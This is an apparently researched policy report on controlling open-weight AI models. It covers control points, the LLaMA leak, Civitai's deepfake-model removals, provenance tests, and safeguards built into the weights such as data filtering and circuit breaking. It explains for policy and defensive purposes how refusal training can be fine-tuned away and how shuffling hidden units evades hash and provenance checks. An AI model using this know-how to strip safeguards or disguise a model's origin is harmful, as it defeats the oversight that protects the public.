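# Enforcing limits on the release of open-weight AI models, and the part open-source developers play in policy

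## How open-weight release works and where a rule could reach it

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy, modify and run. The companies behind the best-known AI products, such as Anthropic with Claude and OpenAI with ChatGPT, instead keep the parameters on machines they control, where the model answers customers' requests. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China and Mistral in France publish parameters as files, and so do OpenAI, Google and Amazon for some of their models. Governments have considered limits on publishing parameters because a model that helps with programming or biology can also help with hacking or weapons, and because nobody can take the files back once they are public. The question became urgent in Washington in July 2026, when Moonshot published Kimi K3, a model close to the best American systems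 on many tests, and US officials talked of restricting Chinese models.

A government can enforce a limit through any of four parties, called control points: the developer who trains the model, the host that stores the files for download, the supplier of computing power, and the user. A limit that fails at one control point may still work at another.

### What a developer publishes

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, which engineers usually call weights. Training adjusts the weights, using a vast amount of text, until the output is useful. The weights store what the model has learned, and the software needed to run it is widely available, so anyone with the weight files and enough computing power can run the model.

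Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) places open-weight models on a spectrum between closed models and open-source models, whose training data, training code and weights are all public. Most releases called "open" are open-weight. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable ones with the Open Source Initiative's definition, and none includes the data recipe that the definition requires. Kimi K3 is typical, since NVIDIA lists the size and collection method of the model's training data as undisclosed. The missing parts matter less to a regulator than the weights do, because outsiders cannot rebuild a model without the data and code, but access to the weights is what lets them repurpose it (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025).

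The cheapest way to repurpose a model is fine-tuning, which changes the weights by continuing the training on a small set of new examples. A law firm can use it to teach a model legal drafting, but someone else can use it to remove the model's refusals. Some developers have tried to build weights that resist such removal. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training by accident, and standard evaluations often missed the change.

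Quantisation stores each of a model's weights at lower precision, without further training. A four-bit file takes a quarter of the space of a sixteen-bit one but loses some accuracy, because each weight can take only 16 values instead of 65,536. People other than the original developer routinely quantise released models. NVIDIA, an American chip company, publishes a four-bit version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* compresses Moonshot's model even further. Both are derivative models. A rule against Chinese models would have to specify whether a version that an American company has altered and republished still counts as Chinese.

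Distillation also produces derivative models, but it doesn't require the original model's files. The developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. This can be done to a closed model through its ordinary paid service, so a rule about publishing weights does not prevent it. US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models this way, and Moonshot denied it.

### From the developer to a private machine

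According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, Moonshot opened Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. A rule aimed at the developer has its best chance during a gap like this, when the public can use the model but only the developer can test, alter or withhold the files. Two government testing bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used those eleven days to examine K3's hacking ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before the weights. Moonshot itself cut hacking data before it released the weights of K3's successor, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

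The files then go to a **host**. The main one is Hugging Face, an American company, where Moonshot also put the successor's weights (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). A host can delete a page, close an account or demand identification before a download, and it has an address where a court can send an order. But the model's description page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, also links to ModelScope, a Chinese host with no particular reason to obey an American order. Anyone who has downloaded the files can also share them directly with other people or upload them to another site, which a government would then have to find.

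Many users send requests to a **supplier of computing power** that has loaded the model onto its own machines, rather than downloading the model themselves. NVIDIA offers K3 in this way. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such supplier, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's own service for programmers handled at the end of March. A company like that has contracts, invoices and a list of models it offers, and a government can order it to remove one. A supplier that rents out bare machines knows the customer but not necessarily which model the customer has loaded, so a rule would have to require checks that the supplier does not otherwise need to make.

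The **user** with a private machine comes last. This person runs the model without going through a company, and nobody else sees the requests. A government can still forbid particular uses. A bank or a hospital will probably comply because it has auditors and something to lose, but a criminal group has neither reason to comply.

### How large the files are

Moonshot and NVIDIA both give the published precision of K3 as MXFP4, a four-bit format. Moonshot trained the model for that precision from the fine-tuning stage onward, so the four-bit files are the original, not a reduced copy. The size in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight, so K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes. The table also gives the time needed to copy the files over a connection of one gigabit per second, and the number of 80-gigabyte accelerators (the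 specialised processors that run AI models) needed to hold them in memory.

| Model | Bits per weight | Size | Copying time | Accelerators to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, if stored at 16 bits | 16 | 5.6 terabytes | 12.4 hours | 70 |
| Kimi K3 as published | 4 | 1.4 terabytes | 3.1 hours | 18 |
| Kimi K3, 2.5-bit version | 2.5 | 0.9 terabytes | 1.9 hours | 11 |
| A model with 8 billion weights | 4 | 4 gigabytes | 32 seconds | 1 |

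Eighteen is a minimum, because MXFP4 also stores a scaling factor for every block of 32 weights, which adds about six per cent, and a working model needs memory for the text it is processing. K3 has 896 "experts" but uses only sixteen for any one token, which means it uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights at a time. This reduces computation but doesn't save much memory, since the next token may need different experts. A user who can accept a very slow model can keep most of the weights on a disk.

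Copying is therefore easy at any size. K3 fits on a portable drive and can be downloaded overnight. Running it at a useful speed is harder, but doesn't take eighteen accelerators if each has enough memory. Dell lists K3 for a server with eight NVIDIA B300 accelerators, which have 288 gigabytes each and together hold the model with room to spare. A mid-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could afford such a server, but most individuals would have to rent. Suppliers of computing power are therefore a useful control point for models of K3's class, though not for an 8-billion-weight model, which a good laptop can run. Small models are weaker. In September 2026, Mozilla put the best model that fits on a single graphics processor 23 points below the leader on a widely used index. But as the leading models improve, so do the models a laptop can run.

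### Why governments consider limits, and the case against them

A closed developer can watch for misuse, ban an account, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) argues that publishing the weights permanently gives up all of these options. The remaining protection is mostly refusal training, which someone with the weights can often reverse easily. Sometimes the model refuses little to begin with. When UK AISI and CAISI asked K3 to write exploits or attack networks, its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

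Objections to restricting release start from the benefits of open weights. AISI acknowledges that users can run open-weight models without sending data to anyone, adapt them, and rely on a version that no supplier can alter or retire. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to weights. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, adds that these models cost less, and AISI's figures support this. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Brookings worries that a few closed suppliers could hold too much market power and shape regulation to suit themselves.

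Brookings also argues that open models can be more secure because anyone can examine them. Open access seems to help people find flaws, but it probably doesn't help developers fix them. A developer who learns of a weakness in a published model can release a better version, but downloaded copies of the old one will remain, and attackers will keep using whichever version suits them.

Much of the disagreement is about how much evidence of harm a government should wait for. Brookings finds little or no support for the alleged threats to national security. Özcan and colleagues concede that widespread catastrophic misuse had not happened by mid-2025, but argue that because a release is irreversible, the evidence may arrive too late to be of use. Both points can be true. A ban would immediately hurt identifiable businesses and researchers, while the harm it might prevent is uncertain and possibly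 much larger.

### How far open models trail

The gap between open and closed models matters because it is roughly the time defenders have to prepare before a new ability is available to anyone without safeguards. The newest measurement, from 3 December 2026, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which takes an open model's score on a general index of ability and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open model, was 177 days behind. K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. Its gap grew because a month passed without a better open model, so any single figure depends on when it is measured.

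Other general estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, and CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading US models.

Hacking ability is the more relevant measure for a security rule, and the gap looks wider there. AISI's July estimate was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on a later model, GLM-5.3. K3 was 95 days behind on general ability at release, by Raschka's count, but in the joint British and American tests it never took full control of a target program in 41 attempts at writing exploits, while the leading closed models did so 20 times on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable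 US models. It completed the attack once in ten tries, on a network with no active defenders.

All these figures compare publicly available models. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, as Raschka notes, so the gap to the strongest existing systems is probably larger. Where developers are based also matters, because if the United States stopped only its own developers from publishing, K3.1 Pro would still be the best downloadable model in December 2026.

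### Kinds of limit

People who argue about "banning open models" often have different rules in mind.

| Limit | What it does | Control point |
|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | Forbids publishing the weights | Developer |
| Licence | Forbids publishing them without a permit | Developer |
| Testing duty | Requires checks for dangerous abilities before release | Developer |
| Hosting ban | Forbids storing the files for download | Host |
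| Restriction on commercial use | Forbids businesses to sell, buy or build on the model | Supplier of computing power, business users |
| Procurement ban | Forbids government bodies to use the model | Public-sector users |

A licence here means a government permit, not the private contract that comes with a model and governs its use. Such contracts are weak. Özcan and colleagues, for example, mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though Meta's terms prohibited it.

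Most of the measures that US officials floated against Chinese models in 2026 belong at the bottom of the table. Just Security lists a ban in government systems and an emergency declaration that would restrict commercial transactions. Neither would have stopped Moonshot from publishing a model or a private person from downloading it.

Just Security prefers to require testing of every capable model, open or closed, and to give those that pass access to the US market. In August 2026 the White House had a voluntary review for certain closed models, but it reportedly did not cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Under Just Security's proposal, the authorities could also withdraw a model from the market if later tests exposed a flaw. Withdrawal would end access to a closed service the same day. For an open-weight model, hosts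 and cloud suppliers would have to stop offering the files, but copies already downloaded would still work.

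## What removal achieved for leaked LLaMA and deepfake image models

Two large removals have tested what a takedown can do once copies are out. In 2023, Meta tried to take down leaked copies of its language model LLaMA. In 2025, payment firms, which are not usually thought of as regulators, pressured the hosting site Civitai into deleting its models for generating images of real people. Both sets of files survived, but the Civitai removal made the image models harder for an ordinary person to find.

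### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, Meta offered LLaMA to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations who requested access and accepted a non-commercial licence. Meta approved applicants case by case. The model came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights, and outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 on all twenty tasks in a comparison. A week after the release, somebody posted a download link for the model on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

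The link used BitTorrent, which shares files without a central server. BitTorrent splits a file into pieces, and everyone who downloads a piece also passes it on to others. The link includes a fingerprint of the contents, so downloaders can check that pieces from strangers are genuine. At sixteen bits per weight, the four models total about 236 gigabytes, which takes about half an hour to download at one gigabit per second. CyberScoop, a computer security news site, soon found the model in several torrents. One user proposed on Meta's GitHub page that Meta add the torrent link there.

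On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent a copyright notice to GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, accusing it of hosting the leaked LLaMA material or facilitating its download. Such a notice can work without a court order because American law protects a host from liability for its users' infringements if it removes the material promptly. GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories because Meta alleged that all or most of the copies users had made of the original repository infringed in the same way.

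That was a large removal for one email, but it did not affect the torrents, which have no operator to receive a notice. Meta would have had to identify the people sharing the files one internet address at a time, in many countries, while more people kept joining.

In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the leak and the model's possible misuse in spam, fraud, malware and harassment. They asked how Meta had assessed the risk of release and what it had done to prevent abuse. The model was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight", they wrote (Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). The questions were reasonable ones to ask the developer, but three months after the leak Meta could do nothing about the copies.

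Meta also lost interest in containing the leaked weights. That same month, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* described Meta moving further towards open release, and in July Meta published the weights of the successor, Llama 2, for most commercial uses. No one ever ran a determined, well-funded removal campaign, so LLaMA is weak evidence of what one could achieve. It does show how little time there is to act, because when Meta sent its notice to GitHub, 17 days after the leak, the model was already all over the internet.

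### Miqu, which its maker left online

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, explained that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of an early-access customer. He suggested on the model's page that the uploader consider crediting Mistral, but didn't ask Hugging Face to take the model down.

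Mistral gave up little by this. It already published weights for other models, and a removal would have sent people to the copies while depriving Mistral of the publicity. Ownership was also complicated, because Mistral had trained the model starting from Meta's Llama 2. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) later confirmed this in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, using only the models' weights.

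Miqu leaked through a customer, and LLaMA apparently through someone Meta had approved. A release rule that lets developers share weights with vetted partners would have the same weakness, because a single careless or disloyal recipient could leak them.

### Image models of real people

A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion or Flux generates images from written descriptions. To make it depict a particular person reliably, users train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on file that adjusts the model's behaviour without changing its original weights. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) describes creators who reported using as few as 20 photographs, and a tutorial that promised a result in 15 minutes on a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory.

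The three researchers from the Oxford Internet Institute first collected every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". An initial check showed that models with this tag almost always depicted a real person photorealistically. They found 34,439 such models, which had been downloaded 14,908,183 times since November 2022. Uploaders were adding almost 2,400 a month by December 2024. They also applied the tag loosely, as more than a thousand of the models depicted people from Instagram, one of whom had fewer than 10,000 followers.

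The researchers then took 15,349 of the more popular variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux from Civitai and Hugging Face and labelled each one by hand from its name and description. About 2,080 depicted real people, with 1,884 on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face. Of the variants depicting real people, 96 per cent depicted women.

Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so their figures describe what uploaders advertised. The figures probably understate sexual use, because uploaders who want to stay within a site's rules have reason to be vague about it, and because the count leaves out anything people trade privately. The number of downloads may also be much higher than the number of people downloading, since one person may take hundreds of models.

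Hugging Face and Civitai both had rules against deepfake models. Hugging Face forbade content published without the consent of the people it represents, but the models were on its site anyway. Civitai prohibited suggestive depictions of real people but applied the rule only to the sample images on a model's page, so an uploader could comply by choosing modest samples. Civitai was much better at enforcing its rule against child abuse models. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images, and the researchers found no model there designed to depict real-looking minors. A host can evidently keep a category of model off its site if it wants to and checks uploads.

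### How payment firms changed Civitai's rules

Other companies had pressed Civitai before. In December 2023, OctoML, which supplied computing power for Civitai's image generator, dropped it after reports that users were making images that could amount to child abuse material (Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*). Civitai continued to host the model files, which did not depend on OctoML's computing power.

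Payment firms had more leverage over Civitai. In an early concession to them in 2025, the site banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped creators from earning money with likenesses of real people and made those likenesses harder to find (404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). Civitai still lost its card processor and had to pause card payments from 23 May, so users could no longer buy memberships or the site's currency by card (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). In the same week it banned every model designed to reproduce a real person's likeness, citing the payment firms and new American and European rules (404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*).

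A few private companies achieved within weeks what the site's own rules had not achieved in two and a half years. They didn't have to identify any models, because they could threaten the income of a business that knew what it was hosting. The threat would not have worked on a site with no income from card payments.

Users had started organising an archive on the chat service Discord earlier in May. When Civitai announced the ban, it also promised uploaders "a short period of time" before deletion, and the copying sped up. By July, more than 5,000 of the banned models were on Hugging Face (404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). That is about a seventh of the number the Oxford researchers counted on Civitai, and the true share is probably smaller, because Civitai's collection was still growing when they stopped counting. Other copies may well exist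 in places reporters did not check.

Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that anyone could search the archive with a public tool, that a handful of accounts had uploaded most of it, and that the pornographic purpose of many files was explicit in their names. One model produced sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager. Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of the models it had reviewed. The company removed some but left others, including a video model of the same actress, and did not ban the main uploaders.

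Hugging Face's later record is no better. It also offers Spaces, demonstrations that run a model in the visitor's browser with nothing to install. In July 2026 AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reported on widely used Spaces and some that AI Forensics had set up itself. Of the requests it monitored, 73 per cent were sexual, and most of those sought to undress or sexualise a person. Only 3 per cent of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of moderation. Two days later the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress wrote to ask the company what review it applied before such a tool went public. In one respect Spaces are a more serious failure than stored files, because Hugging Face can shut one down as completely as a closed service.

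### What the bans in force cover

Until 2026, little criminal law backed most of this pressure. Britain now has the clearest offence. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, makes it a crime to "make or adapt a thing" for creating child sexual abuse images or for "facilitating the creation of" them. It is also a crime to "possess, supply or offer to supply" such a thing. A "thing" includes "a program, information in electronic form and a service", which clearly covers a LoRA file. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, a fine, or both.

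The offence covers anyone who adapts the model, passes it on or keeps it. A director or manager who consents to a company's offence is also guilty. The offence applies to British nationals and British companies acting abroad, though an American host with no British company is harder to prosecute. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and that it targets people who optimise models for abuse.

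A host commits no offence if it didn't know what a user had uploaded and removes it promptly once it finds out. The rule is fair to a site with millions of files, but it gives the site no reason to search them. The site keeps its defence if it waits for complaints, and searching would only give it knowledge that it then has a duty to act on.

No one had been prosecuted for the offence by late August 2026 because it was not yet in force. The official text still marked section 72 as prospective, and a minister has to set its start date by regulation. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gave 29 June as the start date for the whole Act, which cannot be right for this section.

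A separate British offence, in section 99, *Purported intimate image generators*, applies to anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers to supply a tool "for use as a generator" of fake intimate images of adults. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider the tool to be for that use, according to Hanson and Levitt (2026) in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*. A supplier therefore can't escape liability by adding a disclaimer to an obvious nudification app. Unlike section 72, the offence does not cover possession. *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a summary by the law firm DWF, lists it among the changes already in force. Creating a fake intimate image of an adult, or asking someone to create one, has been a separate offence since 6 February 2026 under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*.

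The European Union chose to regulate the product by banning AI "nudification" systems. The ban, which also covers AI-generated child abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. As with the AI Act's other prohibited practices, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A provider outside the EU is liable if it offers the system there, and an open-source licence does not exempt a prohibited practice. But the Act's duties for users don't apply to private individuals acting for purely personal reasons. The Act also treats a model as a component of a system, so the ban may not cover a LoRA file on its own, though it covers a finished app. Three days after the ban took effect, there had been no enforcement by which to judge it.

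Neither Britain nor the EU has banned Stable Diffusion or Flux, the general models that the abusive ones depend on. Lawmakers instead based their bans on a model's purpose, which keeps the bans narrow but means hosts must work out the purpose of each file.

### How a host can recognise a banned model

The simplest check is a file hash, a short string that a program computes from every bit of a file. The host compares each upload's hash with a list of hashes of banned files. This takes seconds and practically never flags the wrong file. But changing a single bit gives a completely different hash, so quantising the model, fine-tuning it or saving it in another format defeats the check. Britain's border officers accept a similar limit when they scan phones for child abuse images. The scan takes about 15 seconds and finds only images that are already in the police database.

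An uploader can change a model file's hash without changing the model's behaviour. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, rows of weights that respond to patterns in the input, and their order doesn't affect the output. Swapping two units, along with their connections, produces a file with a different hash but a model that gives identical answers.

Zhu and colleagues used this arbitrary order to test whether two models share ancestry. Training starts from random weights, so there is no reason for the 17th unit of one model to resemble the 17th unit of another trained separately. Fine-tuning changes the weights but usually keeps the units in place. The test pairs each unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other, using every unit once, and then measures how closely the pairing matches the original order. It repeats this for each layer and combines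 the results into a p-value, the probability of a match this close between unrelated models.

The test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the same design. One of the related models had been trained further, by an amount equal to 37.5 per cent of Llama 2's entire training, but its p-value was still too small for a computer to store in the usual format. The p-value for Miqu and Llama 2 was also too small to store.

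The tiny p-values matter more than the perfect score because a large host would have to check millions of models. AI Forensics (2026) counted over 2.9 million on Hugging Face in July 2026. If a host compared all of them with one banned model and flagged every p-value below 0.05, it would wrongly flag about 145,000. With a threshold of one in ten billion, it would expect no false alarms and would still catch descendants like those in the experiment.

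Someone who knows the test can avoid detection by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, so Zhu and colleagues built a second version. In many current models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and the model multiplies their results together. Anyone who shuffles one set must shuffle the other in the same way or break the model. The second test matches units between two models twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the matches agree. It caught every related pair of models, even when the researchers replaced a layer and retrained it from scratch, but it has no mathematical guarantee. Its false alarms matched the expected rate on 141 unrelated pairs of models, which is far too few to justify a threshold of one in ten billion.

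Both versions need the weights, but a supplier of computing power may offer a model under a new name and show outsiders only its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that compares behaviour instead. A program sends the same random prompts to the suspect model and its possible parent and counts how often both choose the same next token. Because unrelated models also agree sometimes, the program also measures the suspect's agreement with a set of control models. It reports a parent only if the suspect agrees with the parent more than with every control, by more than chance would explain.

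| Method | What the checker needs | Measured errors | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | The file | Practically none on exact copies | Any change to the file |
| Zhu and colleagues, first test | Both sets of weights, same design | None missed among 69 related pairs; the checker sets the false-alarm rate | Shuffling the hidden units |
| Zhu and colleagues, second test | Both sets of weights | None missed; no guaranteed false-alarm rate | Training a new model on the old one's outputs |
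| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers to about 3,000 prompts | 5–10% of reports wrong; 10–20% of descendants missed | Heavy retraining, perhaps deliberate disguise |

The error rates in the last row come from over 600 models, none with more than 4 billion weights. These rates depend heavily on the controls. With only four chosen at random from the more varied collection, over nine in ten reports were wrong. Using more prompts reveals more true descendants, but also more chance resemblances between models that learned from similar text. Nikolić and colleagues did not test against people trying to hide a model's origin, which a ban would encourage. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a newer method that returns a list of likely parents, which contains all the true ones with a probability the user sets in advance. This suits an auditor who wants a short list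 to investigate, but it isn't enough to justify deleting a model automatically.

Distillation is harder to regulate. Zhu and colleagues deliberately count a distilled model as independent because it starts from its own random weights. Enforcing a law that treats distilled models as derivatives would therefore require other evidence, such as records from the service that supplied the answers used to train the model. The US defence bill's definition raises this question again.

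Hosts can't identify deepfake models by their ancestry, because almost all of them descend from Stable Diffusion or Flux, and so do thousands of models that draw landscapes or cartoons. Hosts have to look at names, tags, sample images and the uploader's history instead. This is crude but should catch many deepfake models, because uploaders want people to find their work. One account had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models on Civitai, so banning a few dozen accounts may be more effective than analysing files. Hawkins and colleagues also suggest that hosts demand evidence of consent before they accept a model of a real person.

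Testing a model suspected of producing child abuse images is legally risky, because a tester who generates such an image may commit a crime. The British Act lets a minister authorise organisations to hold these models for testing, which should help those that get permission.

### Who loses access

Removal mostly affects people who won't go to much trouble to find a model. The celebrity models reached almost 15 million downloads while they were on a popular site with tags, ratings and sample pictures. After the ban, a user had to know about the archive or find its search tool. The next most convenient sites were closing to these models too. By July 2025 Tensor.Art, another host, had restricted celebrity models under the same pressure, and 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* described creators as running out of easy places to host. Nobody has published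 a count of downloads after the ban, so the size of the effect is unknown, though it is probably not small.

People who can't make the images themselves can also get them from people who can. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image*, found technically skilled users on forums such as 4chan and less skilled users on others such as Reddit. Users on 4chan request, make and exchange fake sexual images, and the targets now include ordinary people as well as celebrities (*From Celebrities to Anyone*, 2026). The law against requesting an image interferes with these exchanges, at least in principle, but removing a model from a host does not.

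Commercial users are easier to deter. A company that built a product on leaked LLaMA weights would have publicly violated a non-commercial licence and risked legal action from Meta. Most companies probably waited for Llama 2. Civitai gave in for a similar reason, since its business depended on the firms that process card payments.

Determined users lost almost nothing in either case. They could still get LLaMA through torrents, and they could train a LoRA of a particular face in 15 minutes, so deleting every existing one would have delayed them by an evening. A future ban could achieve more against a large language model, which is very expensive to recreate, because removing every copy would deny people access to it. But a popular model has thousands of copies, and a single surviving one would be enough to restore access.

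Relying on hosts also has a drawback, because they can delete satire as quickly as a nudification model, and the uploader gets no hearing before a judge in either case. 404 Media's *Hugging Face removes singing AI models of Xi but not of Biden* reported that Hugging Face removed two models that imitated Xi Jinping singing but left comparable ones of Joe Biden online.

Removing models quickly can also be unfair to their creators. Civitai gave notice before it deleted models, and volunteers copied them in the meantime. Without notice, the volunteers would have had less to re-upload, but creators whose models broke no rule would have had no time to object or save their work.

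## Deep Ignorance and other attempts to build limits into the weights

Taking down a published model does not remove the copies people have already downloaded, so some researchers have tried to make the weights safer to publish. If a model lacked a dangerous ability, and retraining it to gain that ability were expensive, a government could set safety requirements for open models instead of deciding whether developers may release them. Ordinary refusal training does not meet this standard, because it leaves the ability in place and anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the refusals.

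### How Deep Ignorance worked

The most direct way to keep a model ignorant of a subject is to leave that subject out of its training text. Researchers call this data filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) applied it to biology that could help somebody make a weapon. They came from EleutherAI (a research group that publishes open models and takes part in debates over AI law), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, and first published their results in August 2025.

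The researchers used an existing collection of 24,453 scientific documents on risky areas of biology, with a matching multiple-choice test, as a fairly harmless stand-in for the dangerous knowledge. A language model drew up a list of telltale terms from these documents. A program then searched all the training data and kept the documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92 per cent of the total. The rest went to a small classifier, which the researchers had trained on some 198,000 labelled examples to tell risky biology from ordinary biology. This second check can keep a page that mentions pathogens while telling people to cover their mouths when they cough. The filtering took less than one per cent as much computation as training the model.

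The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They left the data for one model unfiltered. For the most heavily filtered model, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged, including harmless science. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the biology test that hid the answer options, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and everyday reasoning.

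Next the researchers tested the filtered models as an attacker would, by retraining them on the risky biology for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The models still resisted learning it. Safeguards that developers add after training failed with less than a tenth as much retraining. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden topic comes up. Even retraining on harmless, unrelated text soon made circuit breaking useless, but it left the filtered models as ignorant of the risky biology as before.

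### Where the ignorance runs out

A filtered model can still use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of risky papers, and filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. This is a serious gap because many current systems search the web and read what they find. Circuit breaking did prevent models from using information supplied this way, so the two methods work better together, but no combination stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents.

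O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the retraining budget was also small. At typical speeds, a single NVIDIA H100 accelerator could do all the retraining in about nine hours, for less than $50 in rent. They expect getting good training material to be the main obstacle. The collection they used, including its tests, cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

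*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested filtering on models of different sizes, using medicine as a stand-in and removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. The largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting the computation by a factor of only about 30. Filtering did more damage in larger models, but the retraining needed to undo it shrank as a share of the original training. For the largest model, token filtering still took 13 times as much retraining to undo as a leading method of unlearning, which tries to make a finished model forget.

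When Rathi and Radford taught models to refuse medical questions, the model trained with their best filtering method, which removes medical tokens from the training data, learned to refuse better than the unfiltered one. This is evidence against the objection that filtering undermines refusals because a model has to understand a danger to refuse to help with it.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, explain why bigger models need less training to relearn a skill. A model picks up much of a missing skill from the rest of its training data. They trained chess models only on games in which no check occurs, then showed them the first check of a new game. The models ranked the player's actual move first among the legal replies in 65 to 68 per cent of games, against 68 to 71 per cent for models that had seen checks. In a related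 experiment, a model mainly lacked the rule that a player must respond to check. A little training supplied most of it, and models that had learned more in general needed less training.

Filtering still has some value. In the same chess experiments, models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as much retraining as models that had learned it and then had it removed. But a filter has to be thorough. Models whose training data still contained 3 per cent of the examples needed only a quarter as much retraining as models whose data contained none.

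Developers of biological models already publish weights trained on filtered data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. Other researchers then fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing genomes and improved some of its risky abilities.

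### Hardening a finished model, or building it in parts

Developers have to plan filtering before training, so hardening a finished model would be more convenient. The best-known attempt is TAR (tampering attack resistance), published by Tamirisa and colleagues in 2024. It repeatedly simulates an attacker's retraining and adjusts the weights so that the attack gains little. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it takes a lot of compute and is delicate to run. Two earlier groups had also found that it resisted retraining poorly and made models less fluent. The 2026 survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* finds no unlearning method yet with guarantees against someone who holds the weights.

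*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a newer method called modular training. It adds small blocks of extra weights to every layer of a model, one block for each sensitive subject. The shared weights learn from ordinary text, but when the model trains on virology, they learn only some of the time, while the virology block always learns. Most of the model's knowledge of virology therefore ends up in that block, and deleting the block removes it. A developer could keep the complete model on its own machines for vetted laboratories and publish a copy without the block.

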